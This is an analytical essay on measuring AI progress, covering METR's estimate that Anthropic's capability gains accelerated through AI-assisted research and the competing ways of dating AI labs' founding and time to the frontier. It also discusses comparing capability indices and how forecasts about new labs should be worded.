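From mid-August to the end of October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

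The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The range for the overall conclusion is wider, which makes sense because this interval covers uncertainty in the fit but not uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing.

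Unreleased models account for part of the result. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models make that argument harder to defend because they continue the steeper line.

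Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The public ECI frontier offers a rough check on that finding. It rose by about 24 points in those two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro, and by about 24 more in the 13 months to November 2026.

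But the two-year baseline includes the months when no model had overtaken GPT-4, which makes the latest pace look faster by comparison. The latest pace is about 1.6 times as fast as in the year to October 2025 alone, when the frontier rose by about 14 points. METR itself warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement.

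METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about that estimate. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The index cannot identify the cause, because different causes can produce the same slope. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times.

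Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

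The estimate has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

### Why the labs' figures do not compare

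By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

The difference between the two indices may mean that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and not at Google DeepMind, but it cannot establish that. Each company chose its own benchmarks, many of them private, and a set with more programming tasks would probably show a larger acceleration. The scales may also differ. If one is stretched at the top compared with the other, the same progress would look steady on one and accelerating on the other.

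METR's figure for Anthropic also includes unreleased models and uses the period before October 2025 as its baseline, whereas a public ECI score describes a released model, dated by its release. Even if both scales had equal units, dating models by the end of training instead of by release would change the slope whenever the delay between the two changed.

A score such as 174 on the public ECI therefore can't be matched to a score on either company's index. Ratios such as 1.9 are easier to compare because the size of the unit cancels out, but the comparison still requires equal units along each scale and the same baseline period. The companies could partly solve this by publishing their internal scores for the same dozen public models. Outsiders could then link the scales and see whether one is stretched relative to the other.

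## When was an AI lab founded?

Most AI labs have several possible founding dates, sometimes more than a decade apart. Google DeepMind, for example, is 16 years old if counted from the founding of DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, but less than four if counted from the merger that gave the lab its present name. A founding rule specifies which event counts as the start.

The choice of founding date matters little for a company set up from scratch to build language models, but it matters a lot for labs that merged, grew out of an older organization or started again under new leaders.

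### Events that could count as the start

Anthropic has at least four possible founding dates, even though it is one of the simpler cases. At the end of 2020, OpenAI told its staff and journalists that its head of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project. *Výzkum, či byznys?*, a 2021 article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, quotes the message. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, the group left in December 2020 and launched Anthropic four weeks later.

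Accounts of Anthropic's official founding differ by a month. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) gives January 2021, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) gives February. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Willison (2026) links to copies of its certificates of incorporation there, and the earliest is also from 2021.

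Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026). The company released its first Claude model in March 2023, about 27 months after its founders left OpenAI.

Each kind of event suits a different question.

| Event | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team decides to begin | How long did the whole effort take? | Outsiders rarely know the date |
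| Incorporation | When did the company begin to exist in law? | Work can start earlier or later, and a division of a larger company has no such date |
| Public announcement | How long have rivals and customers known about the lab? | The founders choose the moment |
| First funding | What has the lab done with investors' money? | Companies often announce a round after the money arrives |
| First computing cluster | How fast does the lab turn its own computing power into models? | Many labs rent their computers |
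| First training run | How long does the lab take to develop a model? | Labs seldom publish the date |
| First release | How fast does the lab improve its models once it has one? | It leaves out all the preparation |
| Merger or rebuilding | What have the present leaders achieved? | It ignores what they inherited |

The decision to begin would be the best starting point for measuring a lab's whole effort, but outsiders usually have to infer its date. OpenAI's message shows that Amodei's group had a plan by the end of 2020, but the group may have agreed on it weeks or months earlier.

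Announcements have exact dates but can come well after the work begins. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in March 2023 but didn't introduce itself to the public until July.

A lab's first computing cluster makes sense as a starting point only if the lab trained its early models on it. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, before it had a large cluster of its own. The rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers both businesses. In it, SpaceX reports that its AI computing equipment drew 0 gigawatts of power in 2023 and 0.3 in 2024. SpaceX also reports that the first cluster at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, came online in 122 days. That figure shows how fast xAI can build a data center, and the 122 days began roughly a year after xAI was founded.

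A lab's first release is easy to date, but it is hard to decide what counts as one. OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for testing programs that learn by trial and error, in April 2016. It released its first GPT model in June 2018 and its first commercial language model service in June 2020. A comparison of language models should probably use 2018, and a comparison of businesses 2020.

Counting from the first release also helps some labs more than others. SpaceX measures Grok's progress from "its initial model release", which leaves out the eight months between xAI's incorporation and that release. The same rule would leave out more than two years for Anthropic.

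### Dates for seven labs

The dates in the table come from the companies' announcements and filings where possible, and otherwise from government company registers or the press. Two of the labs are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that uses computer models to trade. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and published a prospectus for its stock-market listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

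| Lab | Event | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Incorporation | 8 December 2015 | Delaware certificate |
| OpenAI | Public announcement | 11 December 2015 | Company announcement |
| OpenAI | First GPT model | June 2018 | Company announcement |
| Anthropic | Founders leave OpenAI | December 2020 | The New Indian Express |
| Anthropic | Official founding | January or February 2021 | Financial Express; Observer |
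| Anthropic | First funding announced | May 2021 | CNA |
| Anthropic | First Claude model | March 2023 | CNA |
| xAI | Incorporation | March 2023 | Nevada register |
| xAI | Public announcement | July 2023 | Company announcement |
| xAI | First Grok model | November 2023 | Company announcement |
| xAI | Purchase of X, formerly Twitter | 28 March 2025 | SpaceX |
| xAI | Purchase by SpaceX | 2 February 2026 | SpaceX |
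| Google DeepMind | Incorporation of DeepMind | September 2010 | British register |
| Google DeepMind | Start of Google Brain | 2011 | Google |
| Google DeepMind | Merger of the two | April 2023 | Google's announcement |
| Meta | Research lab opens | December 2013 | Company announcement |
| Meta | First Llama model | February 2023 | Company announcement |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Memo to staff |
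| DeepSeek | High-Flyer announces a new AI group | April 2023 | High-Flyer's announcement |
| DeepSeek | Incorporation | July 2023 | Chinese register |
| DeepSeek | First model | November 2023 | Company announcement |
| Z.ai | Incorporation | June 2019 | Hong Kong prospectus |
| Z.ai | First chatbot, ChatGLM | March 2023 | Company announcement |

Google Brain's founding date is given only as a year because it began as a part-time project of a few researchers inside Google and had no formal opening. For xAI, the Nevada register gives a more precise date than the stock-market prospectus, which gives only the year 2023, according to a copy of its text on ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site.

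### What a date of incorporation can miss

A company's current legal entity can be much younger than its business, because companies set up new entities for reasons that have little to do with their work. The incorporation date can therefore be much later than the start of the business, even though it looks like the most objective choice because a government office records it.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. If we used that corporation's founding date, OpenAI, which made GPT-4, would be just over a year old. Google incorporated in 1998, and its parent company, Alphabet, in 2015. If we used the parent's incorporation date, Alphabet would be a few months older than the original OpenAI nonprofit.

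xAI has changed its legal form too. SpaceX uses the name xAI for X.AI Holdings Corp. before the purchase in February 2026 and for X.AI Holdings LLC after it. Neither is the company that Musk registered in Nevada in 2023.

The simplest solution is to use the founding date of the earliest legal entity that carried on the same business. That gives 2015 for OpenAI and 2023 for xAI, as most people would expect. It doesn't help with Google DeepMind or Meta's labs, which are parts of larger companies.

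### Labs that merged

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind registered in Britain in September 2010, and Google Brain started in 2011. Google had owned both since 2014.

The 2023 date is right for judging how the combined lab has done under one management, but the lab's staff had been working on AI for years before then. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In 2017, researchers at Google, several of them from Google Brain, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

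Counting from 2010 includes years when language models were not DeepMind's main aim, since it spent much of its first decade on games and scientific problems. One could also argue for counting from 2014, when DeepMind gained access to Google's money and computers.

Using 2023 instead of 2010 as the founding year changes the lab's age by a factor of more than four, while using 2011 instead of 2010 hardly matters.

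SpaceX's purchase of xAI raises the opposite problem, because it put a young lab inside an older company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) dates the launch of SpaceX to 2002. The company incorporated in March of that year, although other accounts put its real start in May or June. SpaceX's founding had nothing to do with language models, so xAI should keep its 2023 date. A dataset that lists SpaceX as the developer of Grok and uses SpaceX's founding date would make the lab seem 21 years older than it is.

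### Labs that started again

Meta has reorganized its AI work several times. In December 2013, the company, then called Facebook, announced a research lab led by computer scientist Yann LeCun. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. In June 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told staff he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs under new leaders, many of them from outside the company.

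Meta was working on language models before the Llama date, which seems a natural choice for comparing such models. It released an earlier large language model, OPT, in May 2022.

The June 2025 date is suitable for judging what the new leaders have achieved. However, Meta Superintelligence Labs took in Meta's existing AI teams, including the research lab it founded in 2013, so the new leaders began with experienced staff, large data centers and more than two years of work on Llama, which a start-up would not have had.

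A rule that reset a lab's founding date at every reorganization would also be easy to exploit. Under that rule, Meta's lab would have gone from eleven and a half years old to new in June 2025, even though it kept most of what it had. A stricter rule could count a rebuilt lab as new only if most of its researchers and its training software are new. Outsiders would find that difficult to check, so it is safer to give both the original founding date and the reorganization date.

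### Labs that grew out of something else

DeepSeek registered in July 2023 and released its first model in November, less than four months later. It had a head start from High-Flyer, which had been using machine learning to trade for years and had started building a cluster in 2021 that DeepSeek's engineers later described as having 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

July 2023 is therefore the right date for DeepSeek as a company. The cluster is a better starting point for measuring how long it takes to build a lab that can train a large model, and using it adds about two years. Counting from High-Flyer's founding in the mid-2010s would add several more, but the fund spent those years on trading.

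Z.ai also had a predecessor. Its founders came from a research group at Tsinghua University that had run AMiner, a search system for academic papers, since 2006. The group gave the company people and methods, but academic search is very different from building a chatbot. June 2019 is a reasonable founding date for Z.ai, although a comparison with a company whose founders had never worked together should mention the earlier group.

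Anthropic had no legal link to OpenAI, but all seven of its founders had worked there. According to Hospodářské noviny, Dario Amodei took with him the team behind the language model GPT-3. He had joined OpenAI in 2016 and run a team that studied scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them on more data.

Few people would date a lab from its team's earlier experience, because that rule would make almost every lab as old as its founders' careers. Anthropic's history, for example, could then start in 2016. An earlier date is easier to justify for DeepSeek, which could use machines its parent fund had already bought, whereas Anthropic's founders had to raise money for their own computing power.

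### The rules that record-keepers use

*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines a company's founding date in Epoch AI's database as the date it was "officially established or incorporated". For OpenAI, the database gives 1 December 2015 and cites the company's announcement, but the announcement is dated 11 December and the certificate of incorporation 8 December. Epoch AI probably knew the month and filled in the first day.

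A ten-day difference is negligible for an eleven-year-old company. The word "or" in the definition matters more because it allows two different events. For xAI, official establishment could mean the registration in March 2023 or the announcement in July. For a lab inside a larger company, the rule doesn't specify whether to use the lab's founding date or its parent's.

For companies with many other businesses, Epoch AI reports the staff of the main AI division, such as Google DeepMind after the merger. Combining that staff count with Google's founding date would mix figures for two different organizations. Epoch AI also warns that its staff counts are not fully comparable, because many people in support roles count as OpenAI staff, while their counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

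The US Census Bureau needs a stricter rule, because its statistics on new businesses would otherwise count reorganized companies as start-ups. In its Business Dynamics Statistics, an establishment (a single workplace) has age zero in the first year it has paid employees in mid-March. A new firm takes the age of its oldest establishment and then ages one year every year. If a new company takes over a ten-year-old office and opens two others, its age starts at ten.

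The rule is based on workplaces, so where a company's employees used to work doesn't matter. Anthropic counts as new in 2021 or 2022, depending on which year it first had employees in mid-March, even though its founders came from OpenAI. OpenAI's first year is 2016 at the earliest, because it incorporated in December 2015.

The rule can also give strange results when companies merge. If the Census Bureau had treated the combination of xAI and X in March 2025 as a new firm, that firm would have taken the age of its oldest workplace, which was probably an old Twitter office. A two-year-old AI lab could then have been recorded as more than ten years old.

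Accountants have another approach for mergers between companies with the same controlling owner. SpaceX has restated its past accounts as if xAI and X had already belonged to it. The restated accounts show an operating loss of $4.0 billion for its AI business in 2023, three years before SpaceX bought xAI. X was probably responsible for most of that loss, since xAI was only a few months old at the time. The accounts are useful for comparing finances across years, but they don't show when SpaceX began to develop AI.

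The next table applies the first two rules to the hard cases. The Census Bureau covers only workplaces in the United States and dates whole firms, so the third column adapts its rule by treating each earlier lab as a workplace. Both Census columns ignore the mid-March condition.

| Lab | Epoch AI's rule | Census rule adapted to labs | Census rule for the whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 or 2023 | 2010 | 1998, from Google |
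| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2004 for Meta, 2025 for the lab | 2013 | 2004, from Meta |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 2023, or earlier if High-Flyer's AI team counts | Mid-2010s if High-Flyer is part of the same firm |
| xAI | 2023 | 2023 | 2002, from SpaceX |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai each have the same founding year in every column. The adapted Census rule handles mergers and rebuilt labs best, because a lab can't become younger by changing its name or managers. But someone has to decide what counts as an earlier lab, as the entry for DeepSeek shows. The rule for whole firms is little use here because it mostly measures the age of a parent company's other business, such as a search engine, social network or rockets.

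### Founding as a process

Some researchers who study new organizations don't look for a single founding date. In 1988, Jerome Katz and William Gartner proposed that an emerging organization has four properties, which it may acquire at different times:

- Intention: somebody is trying to create it.
- Resources: it has people, money and equipment.
- Boundary: something separates it from its surroundings, such as a legal registration.
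- Exchange: it trades with others.

Applied to two of the labs, the four properties appear in a different order.

| Property | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | By December 2020 | By April 2023 |
| Resources | Founders by December 2020, first funding announced in May 2021 | High-Flyer's chips from 2021 |
| Boundary | January or February 2021 | July 2023 |
| Exchange | First Claude model, March 2023 | First model, November 2023 |

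Anthropic's founders had a plan and then had to raise money. At DeepSeek, much of the equipment was in place about two years before High-Flyer announced the plan, which is why DeepSeek seems so fast when the count starts at incorporation. The last row is a simplification, because hiring staff and selling shares are also forms of exchange, and a lab does both long before it has a product.

In 1992, Paul Reynolds and Brenda Miller compared the creation of a firm to a pregnancy, with a period of development between conception and birth. They tracked four events: the founders' commitment, first financing, first hiring and first sales. The order varied between firms, and some firms took much longer than others.

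By this approach, a lab's founding is a period of time. If it runs from incorporation to the first commercial language model service, it lasted about four and a half years at OpenAI, from December 2015 to June 2020, and less than a year at xAI, which offered Grok to paying subscribers of X soon after introducing it. Much of the difference comes from when the two companies began. When OpenAI started, nobody was selling general-purpose language models, and it spent its early years on other research, including programs that played video games and controlled robots. By the time Musk registered xAI, ChatGPT had been available for more than three months.

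## What does a lab's age say about its speed?

A lab's age is weak evidence of its speed. The time a lab took to reach the frontier depends on the event chosen as the start and the result chosen as the finish, and changing the start can move a lab from last place to first. Even when both are fixed, much of the difference between labs comes from when they started rather than how well they worked.

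### Is xAI half the age of Anthropic?

In May 2026, Elon Musk answered criticism of xAI's Grok models by writing that "Space(XAI)" was "only 3 years old", "half the age of Anthropic and quarter the age of OpenAI" (The American Bazaar, 2026). We test this claim in the table, using three start dates.

| Start date for xAI | Age in May 2026 | Multiple of Anthropic's age | Multiple of OpenAI's age |
|---|---|---|---|
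| Incorporation, March 2023 | 38 months | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Announcement, July 2023 | 34 months | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| SpaceX's incorporation, March 2002 | 290 months | 4.5 | 2.3 |

The announcement row counts Anthropic from its first funding announcement in May 2021, and the other two rows count it from January 2021.

Three years is correct to the nearest year. Both fractions are slightly too low, though they were accurate a year earlier. xAI was incorporated 26 months after Anthropic, so its age as a share of Anthropic's keeps rising, and it reached half in May 2025. Musk asked his critics to look again in three years, when the share will be about three quarters.

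The last row matters because SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and the combined name can confuse readers. IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'* reports that Musk said SpaceX itself was three years old.

A month earlier, Musk had described xAI as "half the age or less" of its main competitors, according to BASENOR's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Has 'A Lot of Catching Up to Do'* (2026). That was true of OpenAI but not of Anthropic. For Google DeepMind, it depends on the rule used to date its founding, since xAI is about a fifth of the age of the original DeepMind but a month older than the merged lab.

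### How long did Grok 3 take?

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had worked at OpenAI, tried it for about two hours and placed it near OpenAI's strongest models. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*, quotes his comment that the team had "started from scratch ~1 year ago" and that the timescale was "unprecedented".

Grok 3 actually came out 19 months after xAI's announcement and 23 months after its incorporation. xAI already had a Grok model on the market a year earlier. Others changed the start date when they repeated the remark. TBPN Digest's *Grok 3 launches* (2025) gives "under 19 months" from incorporation, although 19 months is roughly the time since the announcement. *Grok 3 Scales Up* calls the company "less than two years old", which is true from either date.

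Executives also understate these intervals. In July 2025, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said that Grok 2 had been "only a concept" twelve months earlier, according to Fortune (2025). But xAI introduced Grok 2 in August 2024, so the model must have been well past the concept stage in July 2024.

Karpathy's judgment of the model was reasonable, though Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* thought he might be slightly overselling it. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) also put xAI at the frontier, with OpenAI and Google. In data from Epoch AI, Grok 3 has an ECI score of 139.1, compared with 142.7 for the leader at the time, OpenAI's o1. (Epoch AI scored a version that xAI released to developers in April, which may differ from the one Karpathy tried.)

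"Unprecedented" is harder to defend, because the French company Mistral AI had been faster. DeepSeek's R1 came within about 3 points of o1 in January 2025, 18 months after DeepSeek was incorporated. Mistral Large 2 came within 2.5 points of the leader in July 2024, 15 months after Mistral was founded in April 2023.

### Nine months or twelve years?

Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the lab spent nine months rebuilding the company's AI stack, the software and methods it uses to train models, "from the ground up". Alexandr Wang, who leads the lab, listed new infrastructure, a new architecture and new data pipelines in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026). Meta's technical announcement is a little more modest, describing a rebuilt training stack with "improvements" to architecture,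 optimization and data selection.

Nine months is a fair figure for the length of Meta's rebuild, but *Life After Llama* gives it as the lab's age, calling the lab "nine-month-old". The count is 38 months from Meta's first Llama model, 47 from its earlier OPT model, and 148 from the opening of its research lab in December 2013.

Few nine-month-old companies have resources comparable to Meta's. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Wang's company, Scale AI. Meta also offered researchers at rival labs packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

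Muse Spark also brought Meta back to the frontier. It scored 154.6 on the ECI, 3.3 points below the leader. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had been only one point behind the leader in July 2024. The nine months therefore measure how fast a rich company with an existing research staff can recover.

### From founding to frontier

The next table shows how many months four labs took to reach the frontier on the ECI, under two definitions: leading the index, and releasing a model within 4 points of the leader. Four points is about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

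For Google DeepMind, incorporation means DeepMind's in 2010 and announcement means the 2023 merger. The other dates are the ones used for Musk's claim.

| Lab | Incorporation to leading | Announcement to leading | Incorporation to within 4 points | Announcement to within 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 41 | More than 37 | 23 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 37 | 33 | 37 | 33 |
| OpenAI | At most 87 | At most 87 | At most 87 | At most 87 |
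| Google DeepMind | 174 | 23 | 164 | 13 |

OpenAI's count ends with GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Google DeepMind came within 4 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and led the ECI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. xAI came close with Grok 3 but had not led the index by mid-August 2026.

Google DeepMind was the slowest of the four labs to reach the frontier counting from incorporation and the fastest counting from announcement, whichever definition of the frontier we use. The order of xAI and Anthropic depends on the definition, because xAI got close to the lead sooner after its founding, but of the two, only Anthropic has led.

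Anthropic is faster than OpenAI in every column, and this is the only ordering that holds in all of them. That result depends on where the data begin, because the public ECI has no scores from before 2023. Counting GPT-3, from 2020, as a frontier model would reduce OpenAI's time to about 54 months, which is still longer than Anthropic's, but counting the original GPT, from 2018, would reduce it to 30 months and reverse the order.

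The size of the margin matters less. Any cutoff from 3 to 7 points gives the same order as 4.

The choice of index matters more, because it determines whether xAI or Anthropic was faster to take the lead. On version 2 of the Intelligence Index, xAI's Grok 4 took first place in July 2025, 28 months after xAI's incorporation, with 73 points against 71 for OpenAI's o3-pro. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) says OpenAI had never lost the lead before, so Anthropic had not led on that index in its first 54 months. On the ECI, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had taken the lead 17 months earlier, and Grok 4 only tied with o3, behind o3-pro.

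These leads are also small. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by one ECI point, and the 90% intervals around their scores are about 7 and 12 points wide.

Artificial Analysis also used its own start date, stating that xAI took the lead less than 500 days after launching its first models. But xAI released the first Grok in November 2023, about 600 days before Grok 4. Artificial Analysis may have counted from March 2024, when xAI published the first Grok's weights.

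### Why later labs take less time

A lab that starts later can use what earlier labs learned. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with less than a sixth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored 7 points higher. Some of this improvement came from DeepSeek's own skill, but the basic design and many of the training methods were already public.

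Running models became cheaper as well. In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis estimated that better training had cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a tenth, better software had cut it to a third, and newer chips had cut costs to a third again. Together, these cut the cost to 1/90, close to its estimate that GPT-4's level of ability had become 100 times cheaper to use. These rough figures are for running a model, which a new lab also has to do many times during training and testing.

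Labs founded later can hire people who have done the work before. Musk had co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, and Greg Yang, one of xAI's first researchers, came from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023). Newer labs can also buy better chips. xAI built a cluster of 200,000 processors in 214 days, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, concluded from Grok 3 that there was "no obvious secret sauce" to building such a model if a lab has talent and chips (quoted in *Go Grok Yourself*).

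A lab can also start from weights that a rival has published, or train its model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek did both when it trained a version of Meta's Llama on answers from its R1 model.

Older labs, by contrast, spent years on other research. One way to correct for this is to count from a lab's founding or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, whichever is later. The time to come within 4 points is then about 4 months for OpenAI, 15 for Anthropic, 18 for Google DeepMind and 23 for xAI, which moves xAI from fastest to slowest. However, this rule favors OpenAI, which had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT.

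Starting late also makes it harder to catch up, because the frontier keeps rising. It was 17 points higher when Grok 3 came out than when GPT-4 did. An interval in months reflects the help that latecomers get, the higher target and the lab's skill, and the interval alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The labs missing from the list

Lists of fast labs usually leave out labs that never reached the frontier, which makes success look quicker and more likely than it is.

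Four of the labs mentioned so far were founded since 2021 and reached within 4 points: Mistral AI, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic. Three of them did so within two years of incorporation. But Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had released no model by October 2026. Reflection AI, also founded in 2024, had released one that was far behind. Including both lowers the share that succeeded within two years from three in four to three in six. A full list of start-ups would probably lower it further.

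Labs that are still too young to judge need separate treatment. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in February 2025, was less than two years old in early December 2026. It would be premature to count it as a failure, but leaving it out permanently would repeat the original mistake.

A lab that reaches the frontier may not stay there. Mistral AI reached it in the shortest time of any lab mentioned here, but by 2026 its best model was about 19 points behind.

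### What a forecast has to specify

The forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) estimated in October when several new labs would have a frontier model. For Reflection AI, it gave a 10% chance by June 2028, 25% by September 2029 and 50% by October 2031. For Ineffable Intelligence, founded in late 2025 by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, the 50% date was in 2036. FutureSearch also gave each lab some chance of never having a frontier model, partly because a larger company might buy it.

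It is sensible for a forecast to allow for the chance that a lab never succeeds, but the forecast then has no average date. If that chance is 30%, the forecaster can still name the date by which success is 50% likely. If it is above 50%, there is no such date.

"Reaching the frontier" also needs a definition, since it could mean matching today's best score or catching up with the leader as it improves. Suppose a new lab is 28 ECI points behind and gains 28 points a year, while the frontier gains 14. The lab would match today's best score in one year and catch the leader in two.

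A question that uses the Intelligence Index must also specify the version. Thinking Machines' best models scored 25 and 26 on version 4.3.2, when the top five models scored between 54 and 58. Its new Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 in November, but on a later version. The change to version 5 also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, from 3 points to 12 according to Artificial Analysis. A forecast that an open-weight model would stay within five points of the leader could have become wrong because of the revision.

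In mid-August 2026, Musk said Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period, so the accuracy of his forecast could depend on whether "current" meant the day he made it or the day of Grok's release.

In November, Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5" within "2 or 3 months", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports. This time he gave a rival and a deadline, but no test. Opus 5.5 was also a lower target than it seems, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the prediction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 topped the Intelligence Index.

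A better question about Safe Superintelligence would be "By 31 December 2028, will the company release a model that scores within 4 points of the best released model, in the edition of the ECI current on that day?" The answer should be no if Epoch AI has not scored the model, and the rules should state whether a model counts if another company has bought the lab. Requiring release is especially important here because Safe Superintelligence could build a strong model and keep it private.

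### What age can show

A lab's age is more useful for studying the whole field than for ranking labs. If new companies can get close to the frontier within two years, an early lead gives less protection, and governments have less time to notice a new developer.

Entry seems to have become faster for labs founded between 2015 and 2023. OpenAI took up to 87 months to reach the ECI frontier, Anthropic took 37, and the three labs from 2023 took between 15 and 23 to come within 4 points of it. But part of this trend is automatic, because a lab founded in 2023 that had succeeded by 2026 could not have taken seven years. A fairer measure is the share of each year's new labs that get close to the frontier within a fixed time, such as two years. Neither of the two labs from 2024 discussed here did so, so entry may have become harder again.

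Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of labs with a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index rose from two to six in about six weeks in mid-2026. With a cutoff of 55 or more, it would have risen only from two to three. In August, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, two points below the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Unless Meta's rebuilt lab counts as new, all six labs above 50 dated from 2023 or earlier, so the increase did not come from newly founded labs.

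Leaving failed labs out of the data distorts the average time but not the shortest. One fast example is enough to show how soon an unfamiliar company could approach the frontier, and Mistral AI did so in 15 months. That was in 2024, when the leading score was 130, so a company starting now would need to reach a much higher score.
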